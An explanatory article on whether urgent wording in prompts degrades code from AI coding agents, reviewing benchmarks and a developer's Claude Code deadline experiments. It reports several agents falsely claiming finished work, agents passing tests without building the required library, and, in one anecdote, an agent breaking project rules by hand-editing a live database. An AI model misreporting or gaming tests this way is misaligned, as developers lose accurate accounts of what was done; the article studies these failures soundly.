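# Deadline pressure and output quality in AI coding agents

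## Coding agents and the kinds of pressure a prompt can carry

A coding agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) that uses tools to read, write and run code over many steps to finish a task someone has described. People often add that the task is urgent, for example because a customer is waiting or the release goes out tonight. Urgency framing is wording like this, which presents time as short without changing the task or the time actually available.

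Whether urgent wording in a prompt makes a coding agent write worse code is still mostly an open question. The most direct evidence comes from a small study, *Claude Code in a Crunch* (subaud, 2026), which compared hurried and unhurried prompts on three programming tasks using Anthropic's coding agent. Most of the larger studies tested pressure similar to a deadline, such as a threat or a repeated demand for a better score.

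### From prompt to finished code

Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, define a coding agent as a language model combined with a generic coding harness. The harness is ordinary software that carries out the model's requests, such as opening a file or running a command, and returns the results so the model can make its next request. Without a harness, the model could only reply with text. The first coding agents were research prototypes. Ververs and colleagues date the move into the mainstream to the introduction of Claude Code in February 2025.

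Suppose a developer types "add a like button to the article page", a task that Anthropic's *Loop engineering* also uses as its example. The agent finds and reads the files that draw the page and store its data. It may write a plan before it changes anything, and Claude Code has a mode for this. Then it edits the files to add the button, a place in the database for the count and a function that records each click. It runs the project's tests, reads the error messages, edits again and reruns the tests. When it stops, it briefly reports what it did, and the developer checks the result.

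Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes three phases of the agent's work: gathering context, taking action, and verifying results. These phases blend into each other and repeat, and the model chooses each step based on what it learned from the last one. A question about the code may need only reading, while a bug fix may require repeating the phases many times.

The developer can interrupt the agent at any point, but otherwise the agent decides when the loop ends. According to Anthropic, Claude stops when it judges the task complete or needs more context. So the agent also decides how many unusual inputs the code will handle, how many tests to write and whether to rerun them after the last edit. A developer who reads only the final report won't learn about those choices unless the report mentions them.

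The prompt is the text that the developer types for a particular task. The model also reads the project's standing rules from an instruction file, which the agent loads at the start of its work. Claude Code looks for a file named CLAUDE.md. Many other agents use AGENTS.md, which the Agentic AI Foundation's *AGENTS.md* describes as standard Markdown (plain text with light formatting marks) with no required fields. A large project can hold several instruction files, and the one nearest to the relevant code takes precedence.

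A rule like "every new feature needs a test" belongs in the instruction file partly because instructions given in conversation can be lost during a long session. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a conversation outgrows this window, Claude Code replaces the older part with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. The same could presumably happen to a deadline in the opening message.

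An agent can also hand off part of a job to a subagent. The programmer Simon Willison describes this as the agent dispatching "a fresh copy of itself" with a new context window and prompt. The copy starts with no earlier context, works separately and returns the result.

"No earlier context" needs qualifying for subagents, which experimenters use to run their tests. According to Anthropic's documentation, a Claude Code subagent does not see the conversation so far, but it receives a task message that the main agent writes and usually the project's instruction files. A rule in CLAUDE.md therefore normally reaches the subagent, whereas a deadline that the developer typed earlier reaches it only if the main agent includes it in the task message. The exception is a fork, which starts with a copy of the whole conversation. Anyone who compares prompts using subagents needs to know which kind they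 started and what the task message contained.

### Five kinds of pressure

"Hurry up, this matters" can carry several messages at once, and they need separate names.

| Kind of pressure | Example sentence | What the words add |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal deadline | "The customer demo is tomorrow morning." | A claim about time, which nothing enforces |
| Order to work fast | "Do this as quickly as you can." | An instruction about how to work |
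| High stakes | "A hospital's booking system depends on this code." | A claim about importance |
| Threat | "If this fails, we will replace you." | A bad consequence for failure |
| Score pressure | "Still only 82%. Get it higher." | A demand, usually repeated, for a better result on a visible measure |

The table omits enforced limits because they are not a matter of wording. A timeout actually stops the agent. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) reports that a 60-second cap frequently cut agents off before they had finished checking and repairing their work.

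The important distinction is between an order to work fast and a verbal deadline, because an order to work fast changes the task. If a developer writes "be quick, a rough version will do" and the agent leaves out the check for malformed input, the agent has arguably done what the developer asked, since the developer accepted a rougher result in exchange for speed.

A bare deadline contains no such request. "The customer demo is tomorrow morning" only states when the demo is, and the agent has to infer what the developer wants. The developer may want everything in the specification and only be explaining why the job came up today. They may want the required features without the extras, or they may accept anything that runs during the demo. A human colleague would probably ask, or would know from experience how this team treats demos. If the agent picks the last reading without saying so, and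 the developer meant the first, the developer gets less than they asked for.

Agents already do a lot of this inferring. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis by Tang and colleagues of 11,579 sessions with two popular coding tools, in which developers rarely specified a task fully at the start and refined it as they went. A stray sentence about time can affect the result more when the specification is vague.

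High stakes are, if anything, a reason for more care. A threat could make an agent more thorough, or it could lead the agent to produce a result that merely looks finished. Score pressure differs in that it gives the agent a number to raise, and there may be ways to raise it without doing the work it is supposed to measure.

Published experiments do not always separate these kinds of pressure. *Under Pressure* (2026), a study of small language models, has an "urgency" condition in which the user reports that a system is down and losing real users every minute. The message ends with "Ship something that works on the visible inputs," which lowers the standard the code has to meet. A model that wrote code that worked only on the visible inputs would have followed its instructions, so worse code in this condition would not show that urgency alone was responsible.

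The labels can also mislead in the other direction. The abstract of *Do Influence Tactics Matter?* (Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a large benchmark study of persuasive wording, describes framings "emphasizing urgency". However, the study's "Pressure" prompt never mentions time. It says that the user will be watching and warns of "very negative consequences" for the model, which makes it a threat by the distinctions above.

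### Whose deadline it is

Programmers now use agents routinely, but surveys disagree about how often. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that, of more than 15,000 professional developers surveyed between May and July 2026, 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly, 68% used them daily, and around 39% used Claude Code. JetBrains sells programming tools, including agents. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports lower daily use, 37% in April 2026, up from 14% the year before. Its question covered AI agents for any kind of work and its respondents included students and academics, but even among its developers only 40% used agents daily.

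*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 agent users, and 80.3% said they most often used agents to complete tasks faster. The sample was not representative and was not meant to be. People who use an agent because they are short of time are the ones likely to say so in the prompt, but none of these figures measures how many do.

The deadline passed on to the agent is based on how long people take to do the work. Software teams plan in sprints, fixed periods that typically last a week or more, and a demo "tomorrow" is close for a person who expects to write the code by hand. Agent runs are much shorter. In the interviews behind *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), 15 to 25 minutes counted as relatively long. An agent could fit 38 consecutive 25-minute runs between 5 p.m. and 9 a.m., so for most single tasks, a demo the next day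 gives it no reason to leave anything out.

A deadline leaves the developer less time to read the code and send it back. Reviewing is hard even without one. Of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 51% found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and only 38% relied on automated tests or similar automatic checks when they reviewed an agent's output. Testing was also the activity in which they most often gave the agent a high degree of independence (53%). And 41% said they often encountered agents that claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. That last figure reflects how often developers notice the problem in general, not specifically under deadlines, and any effect of urgent wording would add to it.

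Some of the damage never reaches a product. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* also cites an analysis of 6,000 sessions by Baumann and colleagues, in which only 44% of agent-written code survived into the final commits (the versions developers saved to the project). But discarding and rewriting code takes time, and a developer with a demo the next morning has little of it. The developer is still responsible for the result. Ververs and colleagues found that accountability was firmly human among the early adopters of 2025 and still fundamentally human in 2026.

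### Terms for reading the experiments

To measure the effect of urgent wording, an experimenter gives an agent the same task with and without the urgent words and compares the code. The prompt without them, called the control, is neutral only if it adds no request of its own. The control that Deaconu and colleagues used for programming puzzles reads, in full, "Generate a solution for the following coding problem." The one in subaud's experiment reads "Take your time. There's no rush. Build it well." "Build it well" is a request for quality, which the deadline prompt did not include. If the control produces better code, the deadline may have made one version worse, or "Build it well" may have made the other better. A third prompt containing only the task would distinguish these explanations.

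A blind reviewer is a person or model that grades the code without knowing which prompt produced it, so that expectations about hurried work don't bias the grade. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends a fresh subagent for unbiased reviews for a similar reason: it does not inherit the assumptions of the main conversation. However, a code comment such as "quick version for the demo" can reveal which prompt was used, and even a blind reviewer can misjudge the program.

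Tests offer a grade that needs no reviewer. Pass@1 is the share of problems solved by the first program the model produces, judged by tests. For a benchmark (a fixed collection of test problems) with $N$ problems,

$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C_i$$

where $C_i$ is 1 if the first program for problem $i$ passes all of its tests and 0 otherwise. A program that passes 19 tests out of 20 scores the same as one that does not run. On 1,000 problems, a fall from 60% to 58% means 20 more failures. Pass@1 captures only what the tests check, though. If an agent writes no tests of its own, or drops a feature that the benchmark never exercises, the score stays where it was.

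The same prompt can produce different programs because a language model normally picks each next piece of text partly at random. This run-to-run variation can be large. In subaud's experiment, one task under the same control prompt took 103 seconds in the first run and 384 in the second. If each prompt is run only once, a difference between two programs might come from chance rather than the wording. Experimenters therefore repeat runs. Deaconu and colleagues ran every combination of prompt and problem three times on each model.

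Effect size puts a difference on the scale of that variation. It divides the gap between the two averages by the standard deviation $s$, a measure of how widely individual results usually spread around their average:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{control}} - \bar{x}_{\text{urgent}}}{s}$$

If control programs average 80 points out of 100, urgent ones average 76, and the standard deviation is 8, then $d$ is 0.5, or half a standard deviation. If the scores also follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen control program beats a randomly chosen urgent one slightly less than two-thirds of the time. A handful of runs could easily miss or exaggerate a difference of this size. By the usual statistical conventions, an experimenter needs about 64 programs under each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A large $d$ can also come from a small change. If nearly every program scores between 89 and 91,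 a one-point drop may equal two standard deviations, yet a user might never notice it.

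## What counts as cutting a corner

An agent cuts a corner when it leaves out work that the task required and that it could have done, or does a weaker version of that work. Writing less code under an urgent prompt does not necessarily mean the work is worse. A cut corner is an open reduction of scope if the agent tells the user, and a silent cut if the agent doesn't mention it or reports the missing work as done.

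This definition doesn't depend on a deadline or on the agent's intent, which can't be determined from the code. In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, Ma and Liu (2025) use "laziness" to mean cutting a response short or complying with only part of a multi-part request. They found that models frequently omitted required sections even when the prompt explicitly asked for them. So an experimenter who finds a feature missing from a run under deadline pressure needs to check how often it is also missing from runs without that pressure.

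### One importer, four deliveries

Suppose a shop asks a coding agent for a program that imports customers from a CSV file, a plain-text table that normally has one customer per line. The request lists six requirements:

1. Add each customer in the file to the database.
2. Skip customers who are already there.
3. Reject rows without a valid email address and save them in a separate file.
4. Handle files too large to fit in memory.
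5. If an import fails partway, undo it, so that the database is as it was before.
6. Include automated tests.

Four runs of the agent could end differently. In the first, the agent leaves out the undo step and warns in its report that a failed import will leave some customers in the database. In the second, it leaves out the undo step but reports that all six requirements are done. In the third, it attempts everything, but the importer splits one customer into two records if a line break in the address falls exactly between two chunks of a large file. In the fourth, it meets all six requirements but doesn't include a progress bar, which the shop never requested but the agent added in other runs.

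| Delivery | Classification | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| No undo step, and the agent admits it | Open reduction of scope | Reading the report, or a test that interrupts an import |
| No undo step, and the agent claims all six requirements | Silent cut | A test that interrupts an import, plus a comparison of the report with the code |
| Splits some customers in two | Ordinary mistake | A test with a line break in exactly that place |
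| No progress bar | Leaner code, no corner cut | Nothing should, though a count of lines may raise a false alarm |

The two importers without an undo step could have identical code. Any method that grades only the code would then give them the same score, even though one user knows the undo step is missing and the other will find out when an import fails. To tell the two cases apart, a grader has to check the agent's report against the code. Admissions may need less checking than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, nine final reports conflicted with the record of the work, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial work or failure conflicted with the record.

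### Mistakes, lean code, orders and hacks

The agent that split customer records in two made a mistake rather than cutting a corner, because it tried to handle large files and got a hard case wrong. The two can be hard to tell apart, since an agent that checks less will also make more mistakes. If the shop had asked for a test with line breaks in the addresses and the agent had skipped it, skipping the test would have been cutting a corner, and the bug would have been a consequence.

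It is hard to tell from a single run whether the agent could have done the work, but repeated runs help. If nine of ten runs under the control prompt include an undo step and only five of ten urgent runs do, the agent can evidently build one, so lack of ability is a poor explanation for the gap. If no run under any prompt includes one, the agent may not know how to build it or may lack permission to change the database that way.

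Leaner code leaves out only what nobody asked for, which is hard to check automatically. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined a cleanup method that undoes an agent's edits one at a time and leaves each one out if the tests still pass. When guided only by the project's existing tests, which did not check the new work, the method removed 2,540 needed pieces of code across 6,724 patches (sets of changes to a program). Similarly, it could remove the importer's undo step as easily as a progress bar if no test interrupts an import.

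A developer who says "The demo is tomorrow" hasn't dropped any of the six requirements. If the developer adds "skip anything the demo won't use", an agent that leaves out the undo step may simply be following instructions.

Reward hacking needs a test or score to satisfy. For example, an agent could find the test that interrupts an import and write code that recognises the test's file and cleans up only after that one. This would also be a cut, since the real undo step is still missing. But in the silent cut in the table, the agent stopped early and claimed to be done, with no score involved.

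### What tests and counts miss

A hidden test is one whose code the agent never sees. For the importer, a hidden test could stop an import halfway and count the customers left in the database. This would catch the missing undo step whatever the agent reported. Hidden tests would catch the line-break bug only if someone had thought to test that case.

In practice, many flawed patches pass the tests. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark of 500 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from open-source projects, with tests that people screened for fairness. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that a strengthened set of tests, SWE-ABS, rejects 19.78% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 agents.

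Stricter tests can have the opposite problem, checking for behaviour the task never required. Shen and colleagues had a model look at 52 patches that passed the original tests but failed the strengthened ones. It judged that the issue required the tested behaviour in only 6 cases, did not require it in 32 and was unclear in 14. These are one model's judgments, and the researchers recommend that a person redo them. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* also describes this weakness in tests taken from pull requests (proposed changes to a project), which can reject valid solutions because developers write them to check one specific change. Someone therefore needs to check a hidden test against the request before treating a failure as evidence that the agent cut a corner.

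Thorough work can lower the score. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that fixed a security flaw correctly and added tests, as its instructions asked. The added tests conflicted with the benchmark's test file, so the scoring software recorded a failure. If agents write more tests when they are not hurried, a fault like this would lower the scores of runs without time pressure and hide an effect of urgency.

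A perfect score doesn't prove that the agent delivered what the user requested either. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two versions of GitHub's Copilot agent to rebuild a data table for web pages as a reusable library, meaning code that other programs can call. They scored the results with 222 tests. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agent could run these tests while it worked but couldn't see their code. Eleven of those 12 runs scored 221 or 222. But in 7 of the 12, at least one of the four library parts the researchers audited was missing or unused. The agent had instead built the behaviour directly into the demo page on which the tests ran.

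To confirm this, Ma and colleagues replaced library code with code that does nothing. In one run the score for resizing columns stayed at 29 out of 29, so the library had contributed nothing to it. In a run where the demo did use the library, the same replacement made 12 of the 29 tests fail. The researchers decline to call the behaviour reward hacking, because the tests were genuine and the agents could not read them. It does count as reward hacking in the broader sense used here, which is satisfying a test without doing the task the test was meant to measure. Several of these cases were also silent cuts. One agent reported that the reimplementation was done when it had delivered only a single 1,758-line file with no library in it.

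That file also shows why line count is an unreliable measure of corner-cutting. A short importer may lack the undo step or only the progress bar, and a long one may contain unnecessary code.

Counting tests is not much better. When the Claude version of the agent in this study had no access to the 222 tests, it wrote 10 or 11 test files per run and missed between 33 and 57 of the tested behaviours. With access, it wrote none and passed every test. Agents' tests can also check very little. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' fixes for slow code, found that the tests merged with most fixes also passed on the unfixed code. For the importer, disabling the undo step and seeing whether any of the agent's tests fail would be more informative than counting them.

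Static analysis software inspects code without running it, for example to find formatting faults or mismatched data types, and it can detect some cut corners. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) uses the label "INCOMPLETE" for required functions that the agent left empty or filled with an explicit "not implemented" marker, and a simple program can search for many of these. But it can't detect that the agent never started an undo step unless someone tells it to expect one. Formatting faults are a poor sign of missing work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in its *Research Update* (2025) that 73% of agent patches that failed the human-written tests had formatting or data-type problems, as did 75% of those that passed. With only 15 patches, this is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that cleanly formatted code is more likely to work.

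### Patches that pass the tests and fail review

METR reviewed 15 patches that an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, wrote for two large open-source projects. Four passed all the human-written tests, but none of the 15 was ready to merge into its project as it stood. All four passing patches included inadequate tests, and three had documentation problems. The reviewers estimated that a passing patch needed another 26 minutes of human work on average, for tasks that had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours. These were METR's estimates rather than the developers', and both projects have unusually high standards.

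METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) was a later, larger study that used project maintainers as reviewers. Four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models and 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. They were not told whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure. After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the automated tests. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

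It is unknown how many of those rejections were due to cut corners. The maintainers could reject a patch for failing to fix the issue, breaking other code, or poor quality, which included verbose code and ignoring the project's conventions. A failure to fix the issue might be a cut corner or a mistake, but verbose code is neither unless the project's rules forbid it. METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, so the study left out an obvious place to look for cut corners. Each agent had a single attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the size of the gap may be out of date.

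Experienced maintainers approved 68% of patches that their projects had once accepted, so one person's verdict on one program means little in deadline experiments too.

### Language models as reviewers

Reviewing hundreds of programs by hand takes a lot of work, so experimenters often use a language model instead, but models miss many errors. Shen and colleagues, two of whom work for a company that builds a review tool, gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 agent-written patches to review, all of which had passed the benchmark's tests. After correcting some labels, the team counted 55 patches as wrong and 35 as correct. The best setting, Opus at high effort, accepted 45% of the wrong patches, and the worst, Haiku at low effort, accepted 78%. Each rejected only 2 of the 35 correct ones.

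Errors like these shrink any difference between prompts. Let $h$ be the share of real cuts that a reviewer catches and $f$ the share of sound programs that it wrongly rejects. If both are the same for urgent and calm runs, then

$$\text{observed gap} = (h - f) \times \text{true gap}$$

If urgent prompts raised the true rate of cuts by 40 percentage points, the measured gap would be about 20 points with the error rates of Opus at high effort, where $h - f$ is about 0.49. With those of Haiku at low effort, it would be about 6 points, which a small experiment could easily miss. A missing undo step may be easier to spot than these defects, which had already escaped one set of tests. The models did better where the issue clearly required the tested behaviour, although there were only six such patches.

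Other benchmarks give quite different figures. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether review agents find bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. On 1,000 open-source tasks, the best agent named the known bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time, compared with 47.7% for a model released five months earlier. Performance was up to 25.5% lower on a company's private code. In *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), the strongest systems detected only about a third of known defects, and in *SWE-PRBench* (2026) no model found more than 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. The benchmarks differ in their models and in what they count as a defect, so an experimenter can't take an error rate from any of them, but could measure $h$ directly by planting some known cuts among the programs.

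Models can also find faults that aren't there. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models, all old by now, whether short programs met their written requirements, without letting the models run the code. GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct programs from one benchmark, and 73.2% when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. In 14.1% of the explanations for wrong rejections, the model had invented a requirement. A reviewer that does this might decide that the importer needed a progress bar and record a cut corner where there was none. Asking about each of the six listed requirements separately gives the reviewer less opportunity to invent others.

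The text around the code can also sway a reviewer's verdict. *Lights-off* describes review agents that trusted misleading change descriptions or code comments. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), which tested two small models as judges, found that cues about authority or sentiment systematically shifted their decisions. A silent cut comes with a similarly misleading report that all six requirements are done. It is safer for the reviewer to grade the code before seeing the agent's report, then compare the two.

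## The deadline experiments with Claude Code

The developer subaud described two experiments in blog posts published on consecutive days in April 2026. They seem to be the only published experiments that compare the code a coding agent writes for the same task with and without a stated deadline. In the first experiment, the deadline version was worse in all six comparisons. The second experiment covered more than ten times as many programs, and the deadline versions were clearly worse on only one of three tasks.

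### Six pairs of programs

subaud wrote specifications for three small programs, each with six or seven required features. They were a URL shortener, which replaces a long web address with a short code, a parser that reads tables written in Markdown, and a rate limiter, which caps how many requests a user can make in a given period. Claude Code subagents wrote every version. The control prompt was "Take your time. There's no rush. Build it well." The deadline prompt opened with "URGENT — end of sprint, customer demo tomorrow morning" and added that the program had to ship that day and that time was limited. Nothing in it permitted a rougher result, so it was a fairly pure verbal deadline.

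The experiment had two runs. In each, the agents wrote a control version and a deadline version of all three programs, plus one more URL shortener under the deadline prompt with some quality rules added. This produced seven programs per run and fourteen in total. Another subagent then reviewed the programs in pairs and scored the code out of 10. It received the two files and the specification but not the prompts.

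| Task | Run | Control | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| URL shortener | 1 | 9 | 5.5 |
| URL shortener | 2 | 8 | 5.5 |
| Markdown parser | 1 | 8.25 | 7 |
| Markdown parser | 2 | 8.75 | 6.5 |
| Rate limiter | 1 | 8.7 | 7.5 |
| Rate limiter | 2 | 9.0 | 8.2 |

The parser figures are averages of four separate scores, for correctness, robustness, tests and quality. The rest are the overall ratings that subaud reports.

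The control version won all six comparisons, by an average of 1.9 points. If each comparison were a coin toss, the control versions would have a 1 in 64 chance of winning all six. Chance alone is therefore a weak explanation, and the doubts about this experiment are mostly about what the reviewer was comparing.

Line counts and test counts moved in both directions between the two runs, so the deadline prompt didn't simply make the agents write less. According to subaud, anyone looking only at those counts would have attributed the difference to ordinary variation. In the first run of the parser, the deadline version scored higher for its tests (8 against 7) and tied on quality, but it scored lower on correctness and robustness (6 against 9 on both).

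### Bugs and departures from the control

Several of the reported bugs are clear defects. One deadline version of the URL shortener accepted hyphens and underscores in custom codes, although the specification allowed only letters and digits. One deadline parser failed on tables whose separator row has no outer vertical bars, which is legal Markdown. In one deadline rate limiter, the `peek()` function bypassed the lock that keeps simultaneous requests in order, so it could return out-of-date information. The specification required the program to handle simultaneous requests safely.

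Other items on the list are less clearly bugs. One rate limiter written under a deadline raised an error when the maximum number of requests was set to zero, which subaud describes as an "API incompatibility with control". But the two agents worked separately, so unless the specification said what should happen at zero, neither had any reason to match the other, and an error may be the better choice.

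The other deadline rate limiter had no `peek()`, which subaud calls "a feature regression", but it is unclear whether the specification required one. According to subaud, every agent in the experiment reported that it had implemented all the features, and subaud identifies only one of these reports, for a parser, as provably false. If `peek()` was required, the report on this rate limiter was also false and subaud missed it. Otherwise, the function was an extra that the control agent added.

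The parser with the false report is the most important example in either post because it is the only specific case of an agent claiming work it hadn't done. The requirement, as subaud quotes it, was "supports multi-line cells (cells that wrap, using `<br>` or similar)". The control version supported both `<br>`, the HTML tag for a line break, and continuation lines, where a line without a vertical bar is added to the cell above. The deadline version from the second run supported only `<br>`, but its agent reported "All 6 requirements implemented."

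According to subaud, this is a required feature that the agent silently dropped. But the quoted requirement asks for `<br>` *or* something similar, and a parser that handles `<br>` arguably meets it. The full specification may have been stricter, but going by the published wording, the agent may just have built the narrower version of a vague requirement, in which case its report was accurate.

### The version with four quality rules

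Each run included an extra URL shortener to test a remedy. For this one, subaud added four rules to the deadline prompt, formatted as if they came from the project's CLAUDE.md file. Under these rules, the agent could never drop a feature to meet a deadline and had to say what wouldn't fit and let the user decide. The rules also required input validation, error handling and at least one test per feature, and the last was that quality was non-negotiable.

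The versions with the rules scored 7.75 and 8.75 in the two runs, the plain deadline versions scored 5.5 both times, and the controls scored 9 and 8. The rules version therefore scored below the control in the first run and above it in the second, and its average was a quarter of a point lower. subaud nevertheless writes that the rules produced the cleanest code both times, and that a "9/10 rating" put the rules version above either control. In the table, no rules version has that rating, and the highest score for one is 8.75, which is below the first control.

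The post also seems to judge similar bugs differently in the deadline and rules versions. The first bug listed for the deadline version in run 1 is that looking up an unknown code raised an error instead of returning an empty result. In run 2, it is that the program stored web addresses without converting them to a standard form. The rules versions had what look like the same bugs in the opposite runs, with unconverted addresses in run 1 and the lookup error in run 2. subaud treats these as smaller issues, not comparable in severity to the deadline bugs. They may have been less serious in context, but the post doesn't explain why.

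Even if these scores are accurate, they don't show that the deadline lowered quality. The rules required tests, validation and error handling, and the reviewer scored tests and robustness. An agent asked for these will probably deliver more of them, with or without a deadline. The control prompt also included a request for quality, "Build it well". Only the plain deadline versions had no such request, and they scored lowest. A fourth version, with the rules but no deadline, would have helped to separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of requesting quality.

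### A larger experiment with six prompts

The follow-up post, *Trying to Trick Claude About Urgency*, tests a prediction: if the deadline wording caused the bugs, calmer wording should prevent them, since the agents were never actually short of time. subaud kept the three tasks and wrote six opening lines, or framings, for the prompt. The new deadline framing left out the earlier sentences about shipping that day and having limited time.

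The review was also better. For each round, subaud copied the six versions of a program into folders labelled A to F in random order, and a reviewing subagent scored all six side by side without seeing the framings. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet for all three tasks and also on Claude Opus, the larger model, for the parser. The post does not give the models' version numbers.

| Framing | What the prompt said | URL shortener (Sonnet) | Parser (Sonnet) | Rate limiter (Sonnet) | All three (Sonnet) | Parser (Opus) |
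|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Take your time, no rush, build it well | 7.39 | 7.60 | 7.75 | 7.59 | 8.25 |
| Deadline | Urgent, end of sprint, demo tomorrow | 7.42 | 6.67 | 8.22 | 7.44 | 7.31 |
| Backdated | Archived ticket, low priority, no deadline | 7.31 | 7.22 | 7.72 | 7.42 | 7.56 |
| Research spike | Exploratory, discussion next week, no users | 8.28 | 7.33 | 8.15 | 7.91 | 7.56 |
| Personal | For a blog post | 8.06 | 7.12 | 7.88 | 7.67 | 7.69 |
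| Time abundance | No deadline, take days, quality over speed | 8.25 | 7.78 | 8.28 | 8.09 | 7.94 |

On the parser, the deadline version came last of the six on both models, 0.93 points behind the control on Sonnet and 0.94 behind on Opus. This is the best evidence in either post that the deadline wording did harm, especially since the first experiment also found a gap on the parser.

The other two tasks did not repeat the first experiment's result. The URL shortener had shown by far the largest gap in that experiment, 3 points on average, but this time the deadline version scored 0.03 points higher than the control. On the rate limiter, the deadline version had trailed by a point and now led by 0.47. Across all three tasks, the control was ahead by 0.15 points. That is less than a third of the gap between the control and time-abundance prompts, which both tell the agent not to hurry.

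It is unclear why the first experiment's largest effect disappeared. The milder deadline prompt or the different review method could be part of the reason. The models may also have changed, since subaud doesn't name the one used in the first experiment. Or the original gap may have been due to chance, since it came from only two pairs of programs. The larger experiment does rule out the simple version of the first post's conclusion, that deadline wording reliably damages whatever the agent builds.

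subaud suggests that the deadline helped on the rate limiter because the agents left out complexity nobody had asked for, and the reviewer preferred the simpler result. That is plausible. There is some support for it outside programming: *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) compared urgent and normal prompts on question answering, and nearly all the models gave shorter answers when the prompt was urgent. Their accuracy hardly changed on two easy sets of questions, and on a difficult one it rose for five of the six models. But subaud gives no line counts or feature lists for the rate limiters, so the explanation remains a guess.

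### Ordinary mistakes and steady self-ratings

Contrary to what subaud expected, the deadline programs were not missing more features than the others, and the calmer prompts did not produce more unnecessary features. More missing features would have suggested that agents cut corners under a deadline. The reviewers flagged the same kinds of technical bug under every framing, and none described a program as rushed.

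The post's examples from deadline versions of the parser are mostly errors in difficult cases. One parser mishandled escaped vertical bars (bars that are part of the text, not cell borders) inside multi-line cells. Another left-aligned columns with no alignment mark instead of giving them the default alignment. These look like ordinary mistakes in features that the agent did try to build. They could still result from less checking, but nobody recorded how much checking the agents did. According to subaud, the controls had fewer and less serious bugs of this kind, but the post gives no counts.

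The agents rated their own work between 8 and 10 out of 10 under every framing, regardless of how many bugs the reviewer found. subaud takes this as a sign that agents don't know when a deadline has lowered the quality of their work. The ratings are indeed useless as a warning, since they stay in the same range however many bugs there are. However, the control agents also produced bugs and gave themselves equally high ratings, so urgency didn't cause the overconfidence. The ratings also don't show whether an agent missed a fault or noticed it and left it out of the report.

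An anecdote from outside the experiments suggests the opposite. *The Feature That Has Never Worked* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes Claude Code working on a live service during a show, with users waiting. The agent broke the project's rules by correcting the show's status by hand in the database, which also destroyed the only chance to check whether its code fix worked. When Meiklejohn asked why, the agent answered that it had put urgency first. Subaud's agents never made such an admission, but Meiklejohn had already found the problem and asked about it. A model's explanation after such a question may sound right without identifying the actual cause.

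### How much of the gap belongs to the deadline

The control prompt's request to "Build it well" confounds the second experiment, as it did the first, but this time the other framings allow a rough correction. The backdated, research spike and personal framings neither mention urgency nor ask for quality. If urgency alone caused the gap on the parser, these three should score about as well as the control.

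The versions without urgency average 7.22 on Sonnet, 0.38 below the control and 0.55 above the deadline version. On Opus they average 7.60, 0.65 below the control and 0.29 above the deadline version. So about 40% of the gap between the control and the deadline version on Sonnet, and more than two-thirds of it on Opus, appears without any urgency in the prompt.

None of the three prompts is truly neutral, though. "Low-priority cleanup" and "no users" may suggest that the code doesn't matter much, which would lower their scores and make the deadline look less harmful than it was. The personal framing comes closest, since it says only that the code is for a blog post about implementation patterns. The deadline version scored 0.45 points lower than the personal version on Sonnet and 0.38 lower on Opus, roughly half the gap that subaud reports.

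The same post includes a cleaner side test, in which subaud added an urgent sentence to the research-spike prompt saying that the code was needed for the meeting. The parser's average score fell from 7.31 to 6.81. Both versions contain the same exploratory wording and no request for quality, so "Build it well" can't explain the difference. subaud concludes that an urgency signal overwhelms everything else in the prompt.

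That conclusion is much too strong for four programs per version. Each program received four scores, so each average comes from 16 scores, and a half-point difference in the average is 8 points in total. One program that happened to lose 2 points on each of its four scores could account for the whole difference. The result is in the same direction as the main comparison, and a larger experiment should copy its design.

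### What ten runs can show

Neither post reports how widely the scores varied or gives a significance test, so a reader can't tell directly whether 0.93 points is a lot. A power calculation gives a partial answer. Power is the probability that an experiment will detect a difference that really exists. Suppose the scores under both prompts follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation, the programs are independent of one another, and the experimenter accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in either direction. To have 80% power, the number of programs needed under each prompt is roughly

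$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the true gap divided by the standard deviation. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

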